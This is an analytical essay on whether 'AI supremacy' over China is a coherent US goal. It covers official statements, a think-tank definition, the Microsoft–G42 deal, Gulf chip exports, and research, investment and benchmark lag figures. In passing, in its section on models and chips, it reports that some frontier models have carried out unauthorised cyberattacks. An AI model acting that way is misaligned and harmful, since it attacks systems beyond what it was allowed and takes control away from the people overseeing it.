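# What "AI supremacy" over China could mean, and whether it is a coherent goal for US strategy

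## What US officials have said they want from AI competition with China

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. American officials have said for years that their country must stay ahead of China in AI, and they speak of leading, winning and dominating. Journalists and analysts often call this goal "AI supremacy". In November 2026, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, "even as the two countries compete for AI supremacy", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

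Taken literally, AI supremacy means that one state is clearly superior to all others in AI. The term doesn't specify what the state must be superior at, by what margin or for how long. Those gaps matter once a government spends money and restricts trade to pursue it. A country can have the best AI model while its factories, hospitals and army make little use of it, and a country with the second-best model can sell it widely abroad.

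### Models, chips and why governments care

A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until it predicts the data well. Frontier models are among the most capable general models at a given time. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) contrasts the AI of two years earlier, which people mostly used to look things up and make images, with frontier models that now solve complex, multistep problems on their own. Some frontier models have also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

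Training and running an AI model both take compute, the processing power that advanced chips in data centres supply. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects that customs officers can stop at a port, and very few companies can make the best ones. The US government therefore relies heavily on export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods or technology to foreign buyers. It applies them to advanced chips and the machines that make them. A Chinese company can get round these controls by renting time on chips in a third country. New US rules in November 2026 also targeted that practice, AFP reported in *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

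An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Controls on chips cannot recall such a model once its developer has released it. (Politicians usually say "open source", which strictly covers more than the weights.) The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, writes that American companies invest heavily in frontier models and aim for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work), while China emphasizes industrial use, wide adoption and open-weight models that poorer countries can afford. This difference in emphasis is real, but the contrast is slightly oversimplified because the US government also has a policy of encouraging open-weight models.

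Governments care about AI because it can bring wealth, security and influence. Software that does skilled work cheaply can raise output across an economy. The same software can find flaws in an enemy's computer code, sift intelligence and steer drones. A supplier also gains some influence over a foreign country whose ministries and companies run on its chips and models. But a state may gain one of these benefits without the others.

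### Stated aims from 2017 to 2022

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and by 2030 reach that level overall and become the world's main centre of AI innovation. The Chinese adjective translated here as "main", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", which would allow for several such centres.

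In 2020 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* Relying on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, they wrote that Xi Jinping, China's president, had reacted to a computer's defeat of the world Go champion by setting China "on a path to dominance" in AI by 2030. They expected China to overtake the United States within a decade if current trends continued, and described the contest as a race that America "can and must win".

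Allison and Schmidt judged who was ahead by comparing products, financial markets, research and patents, international competitions, talent, and what they called national operating environments (laws, public attitudes and the ties between companies and the state). Much of their evidence for China's strength came from sales and users. WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, compared with 22 million American users for Apple Pay, and the Chinese firm DJI controlled 70 percent of the world market for drones. But a company can win customers for reasons other than better AI.

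If the next ten years depended mostly on applying known techniques, they gave China the advantage, because it had more data and more people to clean it. If progress depended on breakthroughs, they favoured the United States. They also thought that brain power mattered more in AI than computing power, which contrasts with the later American preoccupation with chips. Although they insisted on victory, they did not want the United States to lead in every use of AI. On their account, China's Communist Party wants AI above all to help it govern 1.4 billion people, and they thought the United States had "rightly chosen not to compete" in that use.

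Two years later the US government enlarged its own goal. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had founded. Sullivan said that Washington had long used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, and that this was no longer enough. He said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

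Under the old rule, officials could leave the policy alone if the best chip China could obtain was two generations old. The new rule doesn't define a sufficient gap, so widening it always counts in a measure's favour, and officials can object only that the measure costs too much. Sullivan was also talking about chips, which are an input to AI. Analysts usually measure a lead in AI itself by the number of months the follower would need to match the leader's present capability, and a two-generation lead in chips doesn't guarantee any fixed number of months.

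### "Global dominance"

The second Trump administration used stronger language. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the foreword, Trump went further and called for technological dominance that would be "unquestioned and unchallenged". The plan's introduction justifies the goal by claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the companies, developers, hardware and customers that gather around one set of systems, will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It gives no argument that the most widely used systems will set the standards, or that whoever sets the standards will gain militarily as well as commercially.

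The body of the plan divides the single goal into several, grouped under three pillars. Under the first, the United States must both have the world's most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them, on the grounds that growth, jobs and scientific advances come from the uses of a technology. The second covers data centres, chip factories and above all electricity, where the White House contrasted stagnant American supply with China's rapid expansion of its grid. Under the third, the government is to get other countries to adopt American models, hardware and standards, turning a present advantage into "an enduring global alliance", and to stop adversaries from free-riding on American work. The plan includes military use as individual tasks, such as AI adoption in the Department of Defense and high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

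Under the third pillar, the White House wrote that America "currently is the global leader" in data-centre construction, hardware performance and models. If that was true in 2025, and dominance was still something to race for, then dominance must mean more than having the best models and chips. The White House did not say what else dominance requires. Given what follows in the same passage, the most likely answer is that other countries adopt American technology and keep using it.

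### Leading in "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the administration renamed the technology it wanted to lead in. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. On 29 September he signed an order that tells executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications. The Hindustan Times, which printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, attributed the change to public hostility. In one poll, 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

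Croxton (2026) noted at the time, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that the new name already had a meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and AP still describes it as something companies are trying to create. In that sense, no country leads in superintelligence yet. The order, however, gives "SI" the meaning that federal law already gives to "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, including a spam filter. An official who now says that America leads the world in Super Intelligence is therefore saying only that it leads in AI.

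To get a better definition, the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to submit proposed legislative language, which should reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section. Those capabilities, amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity, would be hard to measure. The deadline was 28 November, and press coverage up to 4 December shows no sign of a proposal. One may exist, since the adviser has to send it to the President but does not have to publish it. Meanwhile, the campaign for the word itself continued in late November, when Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately explained how, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

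On 4 October the President also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump as saying its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes Clayton on staying "the leaders", and Trump telling industry executives a few days earlier that "we have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead". Both men spoke as though the country was already ahead, whereas the Action Plan, fifteen months before, had described a race still to be won.

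The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, which gives it until the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, are AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The list does not include what the American lead consists of, how large it is, or how anyone would notice losing it. The administration's recent dealings with the companies have had a similar focus. When officials met them in early December, they discussed outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee safety checks, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report.

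### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

In November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in China, Trump told other leaders that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). His position allowed for cooperation with other countries. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains (ANI, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). This approach is much closer to the Action Plan's alliance than to the United States leading alone.

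At the same meeting, Xi called for "an open ecosystem for innovation" and the broad application of AI, without claiming a rank for China (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). The day before, he had presented China to business leaders as a vast testing ground where companies try out new technologies in real conditions (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). After a September summit, the White House had said that both leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the official English texts of Xi's November speeches use only "AI".

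Xi gave the fullest account of this position in Shanghai in July. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and objected to governments overstretching the idea of national security. He pointed to China's domestic "AI Plus" initiative, a policy of applying AI across industry, farming, health care, education and public services (The Nation, *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan*, 2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and new AI application centres with regional blocs in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world.

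China's offers are still partly about power. A government that faces export controls has every reason to praise openness, and training places and application centres help spread Chinese systems. Whether China is racing for the same thing as the United States is a harder question, but the speeches do show that the two governments advertise different kinds of success: Trump boasts about being ahead, while Xi talks about how widely people use the technology and who gets a share. The rivalry also leaves room for common interests. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that, after talks with Trump, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control.

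### A rank, a margin, a power and an event

American officials use "leadership", "dominance" and "winning" as if they were interchangeable, and commentators also use "supremacy", but these terms imply different standards for success.

The United States leads if it is first, even by a week. Sullivan asked for a margin, which can shrink while the United States stays first. Suppose that America keeps the best model in the world for ten years while its lead over China falls from two years to two months. That decade would be a success by the stated purpose of the Super Intelligence Force but a steady failure by Sullivan's standard.

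Dominance is power over other countries, and it depends on what they can no longer do, or no longer dare to do, because of the dominant one. A short lead may give the United States more dominance than a long one would, depending on whether other countries can manage without American systems. "Unchallenged" dominance is a more demanding goal still, because whether anyone challenges it is partly up to China.

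Winning happens once, and the winner can then stop competing. The introduction to the Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which Americans remember as ending with the Moon landing, but it names no equivalent endpoint for AI. By contrast, an "enduring" alliance or a lead that the country must "keep" has to be maintained indefinitely. Supremacy is the least precise of the four words, since people use it to mean either a very large margin or power over rivals.

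Officials could defend the vagueness of "winning" as politically useful, because it lets chip exporters, generals and software companies support the same programme. But two of its meanings have already called for opposite decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and that in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips overseas. An official who wants the world to depend on American hardware can defend the sale, while one who wants the largest possible lead over China can defend only the restriction.

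### What the United States would have to be superior at

The official statements support four main interpretations of AI supremacy. They overlap, but a country could achieve any one of the last three without the other two.

- Managing the whole chain, from research through chips, energy and models to commercial use and diplomacy. The three pillars of the Action Plan, taken together, come close to this, and the analysts Vincent Carchidi and Mohammed Soliman have proposed a definition of similar breadth.
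- A lasting lead in frontier models. This is the usual sense when people speak of a race, and it is what the Action Plan's demand for "the most powerful AI systems" amounts to if the lead has to endure.
- The widest use of AI. At home that means diffusion, the spread of the technology into ordinary work across the economy and government. Abroad it means market share: other countries building on one side's chips, models and standards. A state may do well at one and badly at the other.
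- Military superiority, in which AI gives one side's armed forces an advantage that the other cannot offset. Officials invoke national security constantly, yet the public statements of aims do not specify what American forces should be able to do to China's, or prevent China's from doing, once the United States has it.

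## A definition that runs from research to geopolitics

The broadest of these interpretations, managing the whole chain, also has the fullest explicit definition. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) defines AI supremacy as a state's "greatest relative ability" to manage a series of steps, from basic research, through selling products at scale and adapting them for defence, to the politics and geopolitics of AI that crosses borders. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, published the report in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's re-election.

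### The links and the power behind them

Carchidi and Soliman name five forms of power that a state draws on as it moves along the chain: technical, commercial, defence, political and geopolitical. They don't define each one, but their examples make the meanings fairly clear.

Technical power covers the chips, skilled people and ideas behind research that others then follow. Carchidi and Soliman's main American example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Chinese companies received it coolly at first, then set out to match it. Chinese organisations filed more than 38,000 patents on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) between 2014 and 2023, compared with 6,276 from the United States. Carchidi and Soliman pointed out that the number of patents shows little about the quality of the ideas, and judged the United States to be firmly ahead in research.

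They thought China was better at the commercial step of getting products into use quickly. By July 2024 the Chinese company Baidu had 500 driverless taxis in Wuhan, the largest such network in the world. Chinese carmakers had made their second ten million electric vehicles in only 17 months, after taking 26 years to make the first ten million. The taxis are better evidence than the cars, since a country can build electric cars very well without being good at AI.

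One defence example is an American program called Raven Sentry. In 2020, US intelligence analysts hired Silicon Valley experts to train a neural network to predict attacks in Afghanistan, using records of past violence, weather data, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Within months, its strongest warnings were right about 70 percent of the time, which matched human analysts, and it worked much faster.

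Political power is a state's ability to impose decisions at home through its own institutions. The US Congress can delay a chip sale, and in September 2022 the Chinese government ordered the removal of American hardware and software from Chinese computers. Geopolitical power is the ability to influence other governments. In August 2024, after negotiations with Washington, the Dutch government reportedly decided to stop the chip-equipment maker ASML from servicing some of its machines in China.

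### Why they call the concept indispensable

Carchidi and Soliman were responding to two kinds of analysis that they found incomplete. Some analysts list the ingredients of AI power, as Paul Scharre did with data, compute, talent and institutions, but such a list doesn't show which state is stronger overall. Others stress how differently China and the United States use AI, which led Micah Musser to suggest that people stop calling it a race. Yet one state can have more power over the technology than another even if their needs differ. Analysts therefore need a framework that allows for national differences and still lets them compare countries.

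That is a good argument for comparing countries, but an analyst could make the same comparison using a plainer term than "supremacy", such as "relative AI power".

Their other argument is that without a full account of its goals, the US government falls back on protecting its technical lead, and its policy becomes "post-hoc". Officials and members of Congress assume that America is ahead and that any leak of its technology would let rivals overtake it, so they treat each Chinese advance or newly discovered loophole as a reason for another restriction. In October 2022, for example, Washington announced sweeping chip controls and only afterwards began trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to match them. On this account, a country driven by fear of losing its lead can only preserve it, and its restrictions also sacrifice goodwill and sales that could have spread American technology.

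The claim that a better definition would have changed this is the argument's weak point. The United States may have acted before its allies agreed because long negotiations would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. A government with a clear definition of AI supremacy would have faced the same choice.

### Microsoft's deal with G42

Their main case is a deal between Microsoft and G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. G42 was to run and sell its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud service. The US and UAE governments negotiated security assurances. G42 had already sold its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, and it agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.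 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, helped broker the deal and presented it as a choice between the American and Chinese technological orbits.

Smith said in May that a second phase might send advanced chips, tools and even model weights to G42. That phase had no timetable and would need the Commerce Department's approval. Members of Congress who take a hard line on China worried that the deal would authorise such transfers in advance and that American technology would leak. Microsoft kept the investment, but by August it was telling congressional aides that it would lease its AI products to G42, which gave it more control over what reached the UAE.

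The objections did not last long. In September the press reported that Washington had approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips, including the H100, to G42 after the company physically secured new data centres built only with Western hardware. Microsoft and G42 also announced two AI centres in Abu Dhabi. Later that year the US government let Microsoft send advanced chips to one of its own facilities in the UAE, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

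Carchidi and Soliman use the case to show the five forms of power in conflict. Commercial interest and the wish to draw the UAE away from China were reasons to share technology. Fear of what China's armed forces might do with it was a reason to hold back, and Congress had the political power to insist on that. America's technical lead strengthened both arguments, because it made the chips worth having and their loss more frightening.

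They conclude that political power was misaligned with the rest of the chain. But pressure from Congress may also have produced a better bargain. Within about a month of Microsoft's retreat to leasing, G42 had approval for chips under tight security, and the Huawei equipment was being removed. Congress was therefore helping to manage the chain, if managing it includes checking risky deals.

### US policy in the Gulf since 2024

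In 2023 the United States extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to all six Gulf monarchies, partly because it feared the chips would end up in China. It has since become much more willing to allow sales. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (an older chip used here as a unit of measurement) in the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration cleared the equivalent of 60,400 more, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. Microsoft credited the earlier licences largely to its work on meeting security conditions. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) noted that Trump had said Nvidia's best chips would stay in the United States.

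In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive predicted that other American companies, and possibly G42, would get similar access. Within weeks, on 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* justified the approvals as promoting "continued American AI dominance". Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the administration's approach "Compute Diplomacy".

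The UAE then got much better terms than Saudi Arabia. Under a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence. So can G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

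G42's privilege expires on 6 April 2027. If G42 and Core42 have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule doesn't explain what becoming a US company involves. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake, or putting sensitive operations under a separate board, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Washington may want a way out if chips are diverted, leverage in wider talks with the UAE, or a stake in the company.

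American ownership would give Washington more control over G42, but the company could lose customers. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that they can rent while keeping legal and political control over what they run on it. US law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. A government that chose G42 in order to stay outside American jurisdiction would have little reason to remain a customer.

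In 2024, the main defence concern about Gulf data centres was that China would get access to their chips. The war between the United States and Iran has added the risk of military attack. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) recounts that strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's cloud facilities in the UAE. Six months later, Amazon still couldn't restore data that customers had stored in only one of the affected zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had also struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the US military.

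In one week of November 2026, Washington tightened its chip export rules and increased its sales. From 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The UAE's preapproved buyers kept their exemption from the separate licence requirement for chips sent there (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

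Four days later the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with up to 200,000 for American companies operating data centres there and up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) compared this with the 35,000 each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia a year earlier. Three days after the Qatar announcement, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggested that turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty about US policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

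Soliman still expects the partnership to last. In October 2026 he told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies. He also expects open models, abundant energy and the Gulf's own capital to help it gain autonomy that no single outside power can fully control. Both could happen, at least for a while, but the more autonomy the Gulf gains, the less the United States can shape what happens there, and shaping AI across borders is the last step in his and Carchidi's chain.

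### The five recommendations

Carchidi and Soliman wanted the United States to strengthen several links at once. They called the lack of federal money for deploying AI at home part of a "potentially fatal flaw" in a strategy that relied on export controls. The last column of the table below shows the link each recommendation mainly serves.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Link |
|---|---|---|
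| Fund basic research | Federal money for approaches that private investors find too risky, with advice from experts outside generative AI | Research |
| Train more people | Science and engineering education, vocational training for trades such as welding and electrical work, and courses that join AI with the social sciences and humanities | Research, and the chip industry that supports it |
| Support commercialisation | Grants and partnerships for companies that turn new techniques into products | Commercial products |
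| Control exports earlier and with allies | Less exaggeration of America's technical lead, earlier decisions on what to restrict, and regular talks with allies and Gulf partners | Geopolitics |
| Lead global AI governance | An American-led framework for developing and using AI, with US companies at the front and the Gulf states involved | Geopolitics |

None of the five is mainly about defence. The Defense Department appears chiefly as a source of grants for companies with promising techniques. Carchidi and Soliman also don't propose a way to settle disputes between Congress, the Commerce Department and exporters, although their main case depended on such a dispute. Their commercialisation proposals would mostly help companies that make new AI products, and would do much less for the factories and hospitals that would have to adopt them.

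Some of the advice also rests on outdated doubts about generative AI. In late 2024 Carchidi and Soliman saw public excitement fading and did not think generative AI was the route to artificial general intelligence. They wanted grants to fund research on the weaknesses of machine learning, and officials to hear from specialists in other approaches, such as symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules. Generative AI has since produced frontier models capable of complex work and of cyberattacks.

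This matters most for the advice not to exaggerate America's technical lead. Sending a frontier model's weights to a foreign partner, as Microsoft once considered doing, is a far more serious step in 2026 than it was in 2024, and the members of Congress who objected now look less alarmist. The case for funding neglected research has weakened less, because private investors can leave useful ideas unexplored even when their favourite approach is succeeding.

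### Testing the definition

The report leaves unclear whether the United States already has AI supremacy. Carchidi and Soliman write that the country wants to "maintain its supremacy", then offer to improve its strategy for "achieving" it. They may mean that America is ahead today and should aim to be ahead in the long run. Either way, they define supremacy as a rank, held by the state that manages the chain better than any other. A state could therefore be supreme while managing the chain badly, if every other state did worse, and it could still be open to attack.

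Ranking the two countries is also difficult. Carchidi and Soliman say that deploying AI at scale matters as much as basic research. In 2024 they judged the United States to be ahead in research and China ahead in quick deployment, so the two seem roughly even across those areas. They don't say how much defence, politics and geopolitics should count, and different weights could produce a different winner.

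"Ability to manage" is also hard to observe. ChatGPT came from a private company, so its success may not show anything about how well the American state manages AI. Excluding it would remove much of the evidence for the United States' strongest link, but counting it would make "managing" mean little more than having successful companies. Government actions can be just as ambiguous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on renting chips, although the bureau is in charge of export controls. An observer could see that as good coordination across government or as the responsible agency losing control of its own policy.

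A more practical problem is that almost any policy can count as a contribution to AI supremacy. Refusing to sell chips to the Gulf protects the technical lead, while selling them extends America's commercial and geopolitical reach. The United States refused in 2023 and sold in 2025 and 2026, and officials could have defended both decisions on those grounds. The Commerce Department claimed that the Qatar deal "secures America's status" as the leading power in the field. Carchidi and Soliman can criticise a policy by showing that it strengthens one link at the expense of another. But nearly every policy in their account does that to some degree, and they don't supply the weights needed to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

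One could fairly defend the definition as a framework for comparison, which doesn't need to set a threshold for winning. Military analysts compare armies without saying how large an army is large enough. Used this way, the definition is helpful because it covers things that a ranking of models would miss, such as Baidu's taxis or the terms on which G42 gets its chips.

But Carchidi and Soliman also recommend that the United States pursue AI supremacy, and a government that adopts a comparison as its goal still has to decide which links matter most and what it would give up for them. Washington will have to make one such decision about G42 by April 2027. It can press for American ownership, or leave the company Emirati and accept less control in exchange for customers who would not buy from an American supplier.

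## Why leading in research, in models and in deployment are different things

Adding up the links in Carchidi and Soliman's chain would require a score for each one. Many measures are available, but they don't all put the same country ahead. The figures below come from the 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute. The investment totals appear in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and the rest in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

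| Measure | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI papers | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Data centres of all kinds | 2025 | 5,427 | 449 |

### Papers, patents and notable models

China leads on both measures of published research, though the counts are rough. Stanford HAI counts only papers in English, and for 2024 its database gave no country for 39.3 percent of them. That percentage jumped from the year before, probably because the database changed what it records, so a country's share of papers can drop even if its researchers write just as many. The Next Web credits China with 23.2 percent of papers rather than 17.8 percent, and may have used an older figure.

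Sheer quantity doesn't explain the Chinese lead. China had 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

The bigger problem is that many important results never become papers. Companies produced only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68.1 percent from academic institutions, but they produced 91.6 percent of notable models in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or training-data sizes of several of their largest systems, and presumably they keep many of their methods secret too. Paper counts therefore leave out much of the research behind frontier models. They probably understate US research more than Chinese research, because Chinese developers of open-weight models often publish how they built them.

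Patent numbers show little about quality, as Carchidi and Soliman warn. The Next Web puts China's share of AI patent filings at 69.7 percent, but Stanford HAI finds that American patents have more impact.

The number of notable models is closer to what people usually mean by being ahead, but it depends on the judgement of the research group Epoch AI, which picks the models by hand, looking for technical advances, historical significance or many citations. A model counts for China if at least one author of its paper works at a Chinese institution, and it can also count for another country. OpenAI alone accounted for 19 of the 2025 models. Every model on the list counts equally, including the best in the world.

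### Money, chips and electricity

Private investment shows the widest gap in the table, at 23 to 1, and is perhaps the easiest figure to misread. It excludes government money, which plays a larger part in China, and a dollar buys more engineering work there. Results also don't rise in proportion to investment, since the best Chinese models are within months of the American ones despite the gap.

Compute measures AI work more directly. Stanford HAI estimates that by the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and that this capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It breaks the total down by chip designer, not by country. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent, Google and Amazon for much of the remainder, and Huawei for a small but growing share. These shares suggest a large American advantage, but a chip designed by an American company may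 be installed in Abu Dhabi or rented by a Chinese company. The number of data centres in each country is a weak substitute, because a modest server hall counts the same as a giant AI campus.

A country's stock of chips is an uncertain guide to how good its models are, because developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

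A country short of chips could match a frontier model and still be unable to offer it to every office and factory. Anyone can download Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists a setup with 64 or more AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores about ten points below the top score.

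China's clearest advantage among the inputs is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. But both countries can generate many times what AI data centres need. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts, roughly what New York State uses at its peak. The tighter limit is how soon a new site can connect to the grid. In the United States, approval for energy projects can take more than a decade, according to the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). China's spare power is of little use to developers who can't get chips, and American data centres still consume more electricity than Chinese ones.

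### How many months behind?

Claims about the gap between American and Chinese models often rest on a single benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. One of Stanford HAI's main findings for 2026 was that the gap "has effectively closed". As evidence, press reports most often quote a March 2026 score on the Arena benchmark, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7 percent, according to Fudan University's summary.

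Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. The best models had ratings near 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. Under the chess formula, that means users prefer the stronger model about 56 times in 100. But many people ask questions that several models can answer well, so two models may look almost equal on Arena even if one is much better at difficult work. The Next Web compares the 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The two sets of figures are probably on different scales, so comparing them can't show how fast China caught up.

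A lag measured in months is easier to interpret. An analyst takes the follower's best model, finds the date when the leader first had a model that scored as well, and counts the time since. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. So China trails the United States among all public models but leads it among those that anyone can download.

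Several other groups made estimates in 2026. Epoch AI lists three of its own in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla compared the length of tasks models can complete.

| Month in 2026 | Source | What the test covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
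| May | Epoch AI | General index of capability | 4 months |
| July | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

The subject of the test seems to explain much of the spread. Open-weight models are closer to the frontier on general indexes than in cybersecurity or spatial reasoning. The date of the test also matters. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025.

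Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, which can make a lagging model look closer to the leaders than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind. He thought its benchmark results overstated its ability, partly because they all came from runs at maximum effort, in which it typically generated far more text than its American rivals did on similar tests.

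SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the gap over the years. Once most models get nearly full marks on an old test, the leader has little room to show improvement.

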